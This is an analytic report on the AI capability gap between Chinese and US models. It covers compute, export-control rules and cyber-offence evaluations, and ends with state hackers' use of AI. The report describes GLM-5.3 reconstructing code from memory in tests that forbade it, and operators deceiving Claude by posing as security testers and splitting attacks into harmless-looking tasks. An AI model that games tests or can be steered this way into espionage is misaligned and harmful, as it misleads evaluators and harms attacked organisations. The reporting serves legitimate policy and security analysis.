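V4 Pro used almost three times as much training compute as V3 had sixteen months earlier. DeepSeek's compute therefore grew about 2.3-fold a year, whereas Epoch AI estimates that the leading models' training compute grew fivefold a year. At those rates, the leaders' compute advantage over DeepSeek would have grown by a factor of 2.9 between V3 and V4. If better methods also made everyone's compute three times as effective each year, the wider gap would add almost five months to DeepSeek's lag. V3 was seven months behind GPT-4o, so V4 Pro should have been about a year behind, but CAISI found a lag of eight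 months.

The two lags come from different tests, so the comparison is rough. If it holds, something other than pre-training compute made up the difference.

The final training run alone cannot explain the long wait. At the speed V3's chips achieved, V4 Pro would have taken 7.9 million GPU-hours to train, or about 33 days on the 10,000 H800s that SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek and its parent company already had in early 2025. But those chips also had to serve users and run the experiments that led to V4's design.

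### What DeepSeek says about the gap

DeepSeek's own papers support the view that compute still matters. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the company writes that the gap between open and closed models "appears to be widening" and that open models are held back by too little compute in post-training. It also attributes V3.2's narrower world knowledge to fewer total training FLOPs. DeepSeek is known for doing more with less, so it had little to gain from admitting this, although the first two points also helped to introduce a model meant to address them.

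The same paper reports that V3.2 matched GPT-5 on several reasoning tests, and that an experimental version matched Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. A model can match its rivals on reasoning and still trail them in broad knowledge, because broad knowledge depends more on pre-training, where a lack of chips is harder to overcome.

DeepSeek's later estimate that V4 was three to six months behind also comes from reasoning tests, on which V4 Pro scored slightly below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It is not an estimate of the overall lag, because V4 Pro also trailed Gemini on knowledge tests.

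### Which chips trained V4 and GLM

*DeepSeek-V4* shows that DeepSeek has adapted some of its software to Huawei's Ascend chips. The company tested a new method of overlapping communication and calculation on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware, and found that models ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as they did with a strong conventional method. This does not show that DeepSeek trained its models on Ascend chips, because a laboratory can train a model on one kind of chip and run it on another.

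Judging by its training code, DeepSeek very probably trained V4 at least partly on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek rewrote the step that calculates how to adjust the model's parameters, which takes place only in training, so that repeated runs would give identical results. The new version gives each "SM" its own area of memory. An SM, or streaming multiprocessor, is a processing unit in an Nvidia chip. DeepSeek also built V4's training software on that of V3, which it had written for Nvidia's H800s. This evidence does not show which Nvidia chips DeepSeek used for V4, or rule out some use of Huawei's.

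V4 also shows how software can weaken a control on connection speed, such as the October 2022 rule. DeepSeek calculates that one gigabyte per second of connection speed for every 6.1 trillion operations per second is enough for a chip to communicate while it computes, without slowing down. A chip performing 1,000 trillion operations per second would therefore need about 163 gigabytes per second, and a faster connection would add little.

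Less is clear about Z.ai's GLM models. The laboratory, also called Zhipu, announced in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei chips, a much smaller job than training a flagship language model. A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that new American limits on computing abroad could delay the release of Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5. This suggests that Z.ai was counting on American chips outside China for at least part of the work.

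### DeepSeek rations its free service

On 16 November 2026, users of DeepSeek's app and website began to complain of new limits, which DeepSeek blamed on "insufficient computing power" in notices in the app. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) reports that some people reached a daily quota in less than two hours. DeepSeek also lowered the maximum message length to about 40,000 characters and stopped supporting long conversations after a week of inactivity, or three days in some cases. The company made no announcement, so these details come from users and the notices they received.

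Long conversations were a natural target because they use the most compute and memory. DeepSeek had already greatly reduced both. With a million tokens of text, V4 Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as V3.2 and 10% as much memory for the earlier text. But demand grew faster than these savings could offset. V4.1 Flash, a smaller model, was released in September. Its weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from 15.8 trillion to 59.2 trillion tokens in two months, according to Yicai's longer Chinese account, carried by China National Radio.

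Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token. If V4.1 Flash uses 13 billion parameters at a time, as V4 Flash does, the weekly total is

2 × 13 billion × 59.2 trillion ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Serving six weeks of this traffic would take about as many operations as pre-training V4 Pro, and would occupy about 7,400 H800s running at the speed they reached in training V3. The actual load on DeepSeek could be lower, because a service can reuse earlier computation for repeated text and other companies may have handled some of the requests. It could also be higher, because chips run less efficiently when generating answers than in training, and OpenRouter's figures leave out DeepSeek's own app.

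Rationing shows that DeepSeek had too little compute for its users, but it doesn't show that export controls were the cause. Any company could struggle if demand almost quadrupled in two months, and DeepSeek had not offered its app users a way to pay. A lack of money is an unlikely explanation, though. The Chinese account cites media reports that DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan, about $15 billion, in October. It also says that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July that his team knew how to train its models and the real limit was compute. He had said much the same about chip bans before V3.

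DeepSeek may also have been using old hardware. *DeepSeek-V3.2* estimates the company's running costs from a service that was using H800s in late 2025, two years after the United States banned their sale to China. The stockpiled H800s were still useful, but American competitors had moved on to newer chips.

### The rule on renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if its data centre was elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security restated this rule in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But the bureau had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network did not fall under the export regulations,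 according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The new rule took effect on 19 November. The bureau (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions. It applies to the supply of chips, not directly to the rental contract. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or another embargoed country.

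The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, the measure introduced in 2023. An H800 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H800s. V3's cluster of 2,048 would have been well over the limit, but the 512 chips DeepSeek used for R1's reinforcement learning would have been under it, provided the data centre had no other Chinese customers. An operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing the work among several sites on one network, because they count as a single data centre.

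Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The bureau also began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, except for qualifying American-owned companies.

The market reacted before that deadline. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. An index quoted by The Business Times showed the hourly rental price of a B300 falling from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19. Departing Chinese tenants could explain this 7% drop, but it is small enough to have other causes. Chinese companies can still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, which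 the paper identifies as a remaining gap.

### Late models at Z.ai and Moonshot

The clearest signs of delay come from unnamed sources. Two people told The Business Times that Z.ai had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters. One of them partly blamed American safeguards against distillation. This person said the company had still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but that the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

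Z.ai's much larger model was late, so on 23 November the company released GLM-5.4 instead. It started from a 750-billion-parameter model that it already had, and credits a new design with making GLM-5.4 the equal of models three or four times that size. DeepSeek also improved an old model in 2025 while a much larger one was late.

Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to people familiar with its plans. With yearly releases, its latest public model would be six months old on average, up from three, even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. The forecast assumes a complete loss of access, but the rule still allows small rentals and licensed ones.

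### Whether the controls failed or came late

The argument that the controls had backfired appeared within days of R1's release. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing engineers to find efficient methods. The best evidence for this is V3, which worked around the H800's slow connections and achieved an 11-fold saving over Llama. V4 Pro adds some support, because it came closer to the American models than its training compute would predict.

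RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (Lin and Heim, 2025) argues against the claim that chip scarcity helps research overall, because every laboratory tries to save compute and scarcity also limits the number of experiments it can run. If a lack of chips produced better research, it says, poorly equipped start-ups would lead the field. This is a good argument, but DeepSeek's engineers may still have economised in ways that richer companies had not bothered with.

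They also argued that the controls had come late and let chips through. If the government had banned the H800 from the start, DeepSeek would have needed H20s, which have less than a sixth of the H800's processing power. Training V3 on 2,048 H20s would have taken more than a year instead of 57 days. But if SemiAnalysis was right that DeepSeek and its parent had 30,000 H20s, they could have trained V3 in about 26 days by using all of them. An earlier ban would have made V3 more expensive and taken chips away from other work, but it might not have prevented it.

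Evidence of leaks has grown since then. Lin and Heim noted that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made hundreds of thousands of restricted chip dies for Huawei, and Nanos and colleagues estimate that smuggling and other routes have brought more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips into China. Brookings had already named the black market and remote access as weaknesses in January 2025, so the two sides agree that the leaks exist but disagree about whether closing them would help.

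CSIS's position was closer to Lin and Heim's, but more modest. It argued that the controls can at best slow China, and only if the United States prevents large-scale smuggling and keeps Huawei and its manufacturer SMIC from offering a good alternative to Nvidia. It expected both to be very hard. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028.

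Events since early 2025 fit Lin and Heim's account better on the main point. Lin and Heim expected the chip shortage to matter most for running models and for experiments, and DeepSeek has since rationed its service and increased its training compute slowly. Neither fact proves that the controls were responsible.

The November rule offers a better test than the release of more efficient Chinese models, which both sides expect, because some laboratories depend on rented chips abroad much more than others. If Moonshot loses that access in February but keeps releasing models every six months without falling further behind, Brookings' case will be much stronger. If it does fall further behind while Chinese laboratories with enough chips at home do not, that will be good evidence that computing power still limits what Chinese laboratories can do.

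Even this test is flawed, because American companies are making distillation harder while chips are becoming scarcer. Either change could already explain Z.ai's delay. To separate their effects, an analyst would need to know how many chips each laboratory lost and how much it relied on American models' answers.

### How far the gap could widen

Rhodium Group has estimated how the compute gap might develop under two American policies. The estimates compare all the AI compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies. Under the first policy, which Rhodium calls transactional, Chinese companies could rent American chips through the large American cloud providers. Under the second, the United States would strictly enforce its restrictions on smuggling and remote access, and withdraw Nvidia's licences to sell its H200 chip to China.

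Strict enforcement would have a large effect quickly, doubling the gap in 2027 from 6 to 1 to 12 to 1. By 2030 the result would depend just as much on how many chips China could make. The lags in brackets apply the earlier formula, with training compute growing fivefold a year and methods improving threefold:

| American policy | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
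|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 to 1 (7 months) | 3 to 1 (5 months) |
| Strict enforcement | 17 to 1 (13 months) | 5 to 1 (7 months) |

Enforcement would multiply the gap by 3.4 if Chinese production were weak, but by only 1.7 if it were strong. Lenient controls and weak production could lead to the same 5-to-1 gap as strict controls and strong production, so an analyst who knew only the 2030 ratio could not tell whether enforcement had worked.

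The lags are more speculative than the ratios because they also depend on the formula's assumptions. If growth in training compute slowed to 2.5-fold a year, a gap of 17 to 1 would mean a lag of about 17 months. Rhodium expects a muddle between the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House will probably keep the United States from committing fully to either.

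## How well a general lag predicts cyber skill

In the 2026 tests, a Chinese model's general lag predicted its cyber lag to within about three months, but it predicted the number of attacks the model could complete much less accurately. Chip counts alone would suggest a somewhat longer lag. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. With training compute growing fivefold a year, this roughly sevenfold difference corresponds to a lag of six to nine months, depending on how fast methods improve.

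### Capture-the-flag tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's spring 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro included 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges from a training platform at Arizona State University. In each one, the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieves a hidden piece of text, the flag, as proof. CAISI reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71% of the challenges, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved 46% and V4 Pro solved 32%.

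With 285 challenges, the American models' scores have a standard error of about three percentage points. V4 Pro's score is less certain because CAISI ran it on only some of the challenges and estimated the full result with the statistical method it uses for its general scores. But sampling error is far too small to explain a 39-point gap.

Converting that gap into months is harder, because it requires an older frontier model that also scored about 32%. The only American model with that score in CAISI's comparison is GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap model that was never at the frontier. CAISI's table has no capture-the-flag score for GPT-5, which matched V4 Pro in general capability. The result shows that V4 Pro was well behind in cyber, but not whether it was further behind there than in other subjects.

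### Short tasks and long attacks

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper matches each open-weight model with a closed one that performs about as well, and measures the time between their releases. AISI found a lag of four to seven months for V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

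AISI's main evidence is a set of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as cryptography or analysing a program without its source code. Eighteen suit people with a technical background but little security experience, eight usually need more than ten years in the field, and the other 44 fall in between. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, and this held at all four levels of difficulty. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also ran its full set of 96 tasks with a much higher limit on text, and each Chinese model still matched the same American ones, so the lower limit does not explain the lag.

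AISI also tested whether models could carry out a long attack without help. Its simulated company network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4 Pro and had not been among the best models at cyber even when new. V4 Pro's lag on this test was therefore probably longer than seven months, the top of AISI's headline range.

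AISI gives the long attacks less weight because it has only a few such networks. When a model stalls, the testers also can't tell whether it lacks the cyber skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. The drop in the lag from 6–10 months to 4–7 months is encouraging for Chinese developers, but it depends on two new models, and the old and new ranges overlap.

CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 offers the cleanest comparison between a general lag and a cyber lag, because the same testers measured both with the same method. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was six months behind in general capability but four months behind in cyber, where it matched Opus 4.6. The model's developer had not published any cyber scores.

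### Kimi K3's large gap in scores

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and a week later UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint preliminary assessment. They used ExploitBench, a public Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model has to build the most powerful exploit it can, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw. It earns marks for each level it reaches, from crashing the program to running any code on the target.

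The leading American models averaged 76.2%, K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 did not reach the top level on any of the 41 flaws, while the American models reached it on 20 on average. A model that reached it 7% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of scoring zero out of 41, so K3 may not be completely incapable of reaching that level, though its success rate is clearly far below that of the American models.

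On the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. One success is too few to establish a rate, since a model with a 10% chance of success would fail all ten attempts about a third of the time. The network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had made sure there was a route through it.

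The American models had opened most of these large gaps in a few months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April, scored only 41% on ExploitBench in CAISI's test of GLM-5.2. In May, Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had reached the top level on 21 of the 41 flaws. The only other model on the scoreboard to reach that level did so on two flaws, and it needed specially built software around it.

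K3 was better at cyber tasks than GLM-5.2, which had matched a model from February, and worse than GPT-5.5 from April. That puts its cyber lag at roughly three to five months, close to the general lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months based on Epoch AI's preliminary score. The cyber estimate is rough because the two institutes could run only some of their tests on K3 and based its overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone. If the estimate is about right, K3's general lag predicted its cyber lag well, but nobody could have predicted from either lag that K3 would fail at something the leading models did half the time.

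### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2, and published its own cyber results. Baptista and Chen of Reuters compared them with Z.ai's figures for Mythos 5, a version of Anthropic's Fable 5 without cyber safeguards that only vetted organisations can use:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding and confirming known flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
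| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Exploit-building tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Exploit-building tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

A developer's own scores deserve some suspicion, but Z.ai reported three results on which its model clearly lost, which makes the set more believable.

Anthropic then ran its own test, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. If both models had the same number of attempts, their success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 4.6 points between two equally good models, so the test cannot show which is better. The uncertainty is larger if some attempts targeted the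 same flaw.

Anthropic, as a competitor, had reasons to present GLM-5.3 as dangerous, but other results support its comparison. Z.ai's score of 54.4% on ExploitBench is just below the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, though the two tests may have used different settings. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

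CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and, as Fasano and colleagues note, called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. That ranking covers only open-weight models, so it does not establish how close GLM-5.3 had come to the closed ones.

Epoch AI estimated the gap between open-weight and closed models with a cyber version of its capabilities index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives GLM-5.3's score as 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165, and the best closed models in October scored 171. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some of these scores come from only a few tests.

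Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route, complete steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. It completed three scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it still trails the leading models. GPT-5.2 was the first closed model to produce similar results, about eight months before GLM-5.3. With only 13 scenarios, one lucky run could have raised the score by about eight percentage points.

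### Why the answers differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how Epoch AI and AISI count the months. Epoch AI counted back from October, although Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 in August. AISI counts the months between the two models' releases, and Epoch AI's scores give a lag of only four to five months by that method. The table uses AISI's method for all the cyber lags. The general lags come from CAISI for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and from Epoch AI for K3.

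| Model | General lag | Cyber lag, short tasks or combined scores | Cyber lag, long attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | 5 months | over 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 4 months | nearly 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 months | roughly 3–5 months | – |
| GLM-5.3 | – | 4–5 months | about 8 months |

The choice of task matters more. On short tasks the Chinese models did better than their general lag would suggest, and on long attacks they did about as well or slightly worse. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages of long attacks but solved nothing in one set of long challenges. K3 was much better at keeping track of an attack and recovering from setbacks, but it had no confirmed success on Irregular's hardest set.

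Chinese models are also closer to the frontier at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was about as good as leading American models at finding flaws in tests by two outside companies, Graphistry and Semgrep. That same summer, GLM-5.2 scored less than a third as high as those models on ExploitBench. One reason may be that tests of finding flaws have become too easy. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) shows that newer, harder cyber benchmarks revealed differences hidden by older ones, on which strong models score close to the maximum. The two scores of about 84% on CyberGym may hide such a difference.

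Targeted training can also cause a model's cyber skill to diverge from its general capability. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes all of its gains to training done after the base model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. However, Z.ai described some of the model's cyber skills as "emergent", which suggests they were a by-product of other training.

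The ExploitBench score rose from 24% for GLM-5.2 to 54% for GLM-5.3 in two months, if Z.ai's figure is comparable with the joint test. An analyst who estimated GLM-5.3's ability from its pre-training compute would have expected no change. The extra training also used computing power, but nobody outside the company knows how much. Compute-based estimates are weakest in cases like this, because a laboratory can improve one skill without adding chips or enlarging its model.

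The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did so badly on exploits. This is plausible because a student model can learn only from its teacher's outputs, and American companies restrict their models' help with exploits. Distillation would then give a laboratory more general skill than cyber skill. Z.ai's practice environments offered another way to learn, and GLM-5.3's progress is consistent with that. But no test has separated the effect of distillation from other differences between the two models.

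Testers also differ in how hard they try to draw out a model's ability. AISI did no special tuning for the open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. A determined user could get more out of them, just as the model that reached ExploitBench's top level did so only with specially built software. But more effort does not necessarily help the weaker model catch up. In Z.ai's timed test, extending the limit from two hours to six raised GLM-5.3's total by 24% and Mythos 5's by 36%, which widened the gap.

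In both its GLM-5.2 assessment and the joint test of K3, CAISI evaluated American models with their system-level safeguards switched off. This is the right choice for measuring what a laboratory can build, but it makes the American models look more useful for attacks than an ordinary customer would find them.

Measuring the lag is also complicated because some of the strongest American models never go on general sale. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 came out a little over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but nearly six months after Anthropic's own staff first had it. An agency worried about what American companies could do with their private models would need the longer count, while a company that wants to know when attackers might get similar abilities should use the open-weight model's release date.

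### When GLM-5.3 remembered the answers

In one group of tests, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. This code sometimes provided an early clue and sometimes only supported a conclusion the model had already reached. The rules of these tests did not forbid using remembered code.

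In separate tests, Irregular did forbid GLM-5.3 to write out code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers. This was cheating in the ordinary sense, and a tester who checked only the answers would have counted it as skill.

A model that remembers the original code can notice what the testers have changed. That would not help it find an undiscovered flaw in real software, because the original code would contain the flaw too. Scores from such tests may therefore overstate how well GLM-5.3 finds new flaws. CyberGym may have a similar weakness because it uses known flaws, which a model could have read about in training.

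Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, so memorisation does not necessarily make GLM-5.3 look better relative to them. Pogorelec gives no comparable percentage for closed models, so the lag cannot be corrected for memorisation. The finding is less relevant to Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, where the model had to work through a simulated network.

### Whether the six-month lead still holds

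In their November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China wrote that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind the American frontier" in critical areas, particularly cyber. They cited Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview and CAISI's ranking of GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

If six months is meant as a minimum, the committees are right. AISI's range of six to ten months for most of 2025 fits that, but in 2026 both AISI and CAISI found GLM-5.2 only four months behind. This is better evidence than the committees cited. Anthropic's test found near-equality on only one kind of task, and with a model that was no longer the best by then. CAISI's ranking is irrelevant to the American lead.

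Six months is still fairly accurate as an estimate of the typical lag. On long attacks, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind and V4 Pro was further behind, and in October Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months. The best closed models that month were 11 points ahead of GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's cyber index, more than twice the gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview, though the committees' wording could leave a reader thinking that Chinese models had caught up.

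Newer general results give only a rough estimate of a model's cyber lag. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found on 3 December that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models. If its cyber lag is within three months of that figure, as it was for the earlier models, it could be anywhere from almost nothing to six months.

The word "safely" is harder to defend at any of these figures. A lag protects people only if defenders use the time to find and repair flaws. The organisations to which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview early used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, so the head start was valuable. But flaws also have to be repaired, and users are not protected until they install the repairs. Bogaart and colleagues report that, in a controlled test, GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of Firefox from flaws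 whose repairs had not yet reached users. Whether the Chinese model was four months behind or seven would have made little difference to those users.

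## What the estimate says about a state's cyber and intelligence services

A government's hackers can use models built in other countries, so the computing power of a country's laboratories is a weak guide to what its intelligence services can do. It is a better guide to their capacity for very large-scale work, such as reading intercepted messages, and to what they would have left if foreign companies cut off their access.

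### Spying with someone else's model

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that used its model, Claude. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group ran the operation. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. AISI's tests put Chinese open-weight models of that period six to ten months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks, but the lag made no difference to this group because it could use an American model.

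The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking a password, none of which looked suspicious alone. They mostly used ordinary open-source hacking tools.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying a database and sorting its contents by intelligence value, and a person spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to steal. But Claude reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to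 check everything it reported.

Anthropic did not publish the server addresses or file fingerprints that other investigators would need to look for the same group, and it did not explain how it had traced the operation to the Chinese state. It also did not say what the 80 to 90% measures. Claude sent several requests a second at its busiest, so its share of commands would be much higher than its share of decisions. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking methods, gives much the same account but describes the group more cautiously as having a "likely China nexus". Anthropic could see what the operators asked Claude to do, so its account is good evidence of the method but weaker evidence of who was giving the orders.

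If Anthropic is right about the group, a Chinese service carried out this operation with a model that was neither trained nor run on Chinese chips. But Anthropic could end the service's access, and did so over the next ten days by banning accounts as it found them.

A downloaded model does not have that drawback, and by mid-2026 Chinese-speaking hackers were using Chinese models. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026), by the security company Hunt.io, describes 2,431 files the company found in an unprotected folder on a server in Hong Kong. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to run commands and keep track of the work. They connected it to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which planned the attacks and wrote the scripts. They scanned more than 5,890 government computers in ten countries and broke into government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan and into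 two companies in Taiwan. Hunt.io considers the evidence consistent with a group based in China but does not name one. Its *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (September 2026) describes a separate campaign whose targets included the archives of Taiwan's Kuomintang party.

V4 Pro did poorly on AISI's long simulated attack but was good enough for these break-ins. The operators got into the Thai system with SQL injection, a decades-old trick in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. At one of the Taiwanese companies, they found access keys that its programmers had left in public web pages. A few months' lag behind the best American model hardly matters against targets this poorly protected.

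North Korea is an even clearer case of a country whose hackers are hard to judge by its laboratories. The South Korean security firm Genians found that the hacking group Kimsuky had set up software for running AI models on its own machines. *North Korean Hacker Kim Sukki Launches AI-Powered Attack* (An, 2026) links Kimsuky to North Korea's main military intelligence agency. The group could use the software to search and analyse documents without sending them to an outside company, according to NDTV's *North Korean Hackers Develop AI Tools To Automate Cyberattacks*. Genians' discovery does not show that the tools worked well, but an assessor who looked only for North Korean laboratories with large numbers of chips would have missed them.

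A service could also steal a closed model's parameters. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. Unlike a group that rents access to Claude, the service would need its own chips to run the stolen model, though far fewer than the developer needed to train it.

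### What an attack costs

AISI published prices along with its test results. Each attempt at its simulated company network could use up to 100 million tokens. At the developers' advertised prices, an attempt that used them all cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The table scales these costs up to a large campaign.

| | Claude Opus | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
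|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | $85 | $46 | $1.19 |
| 10,000 attempts | $850,000 | $460,000 | $11,900 |
| 10,000 attempts a day for a year | $310 million | $168 million | $4.3 million |

Ten thousand attempts is already a lot. CFOtech Asia reports that Murky Panda, a group linked to China, targeted 340 organisations, so 10,000 attempts would allow about 29 at each. AISI estimates that a complete attack would take a human expert 20 hours. At that rate, 10,000 complete attacks would take about 100 people a year of work.

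Prices can hide subsidies, so it is worth checking how many chips the work would need. Ten thousand attempts of 100 million tokens come to a trillion tokens. For V4 Pro, with 49 billion active parameters, that means:

2 × 49 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 9.8 × 10²² FLOP

That is about 1% of the compute DeepSeek used to pre-train V4 Pro. At the speed DeepSeek's H800s reached in training V3, the work would take about 79,000 GPU-hours, or 3,300 chips running for one day. The true number is probably lower, because an agent rereads the same text at every step and the service can reuse most of the earlier computation. If DeepSeek's price covers its costs and an H800 rents for $2 an hour, about 250 chips would be enough.

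A service could therefore make 10,000 attempts once on a small cluster over a few weeks. Chip scarcity would begin to matter at around 10,000 attempts every day, which would occupy between 250 and 3,300 H800s all year. The upper figure is larger than the cluster that trained V3. Diverting that many chips would noticeably reduce a single laboratory's computing capacity but not China's as a whole, since Tencent alone has leased about 100,000 advanced chips in South-East Asia. Even a large error in the estimate of undisclosed compute would not change that conclusion.

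A low price per attempt is worth less if the attempts fail. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, so V4 Pro was about 45 times cheaper for work it could do reliably. On a harder attack, it would lose its price advantage if it succeeded less than about one seventieth as often as a model that costs $85 an attempt. AISI's prices also leave out the risk of detection, because its simulated network had no defenders. On a real network, dozens of failed attempts may alert the target and end a spy's chance of getting in.

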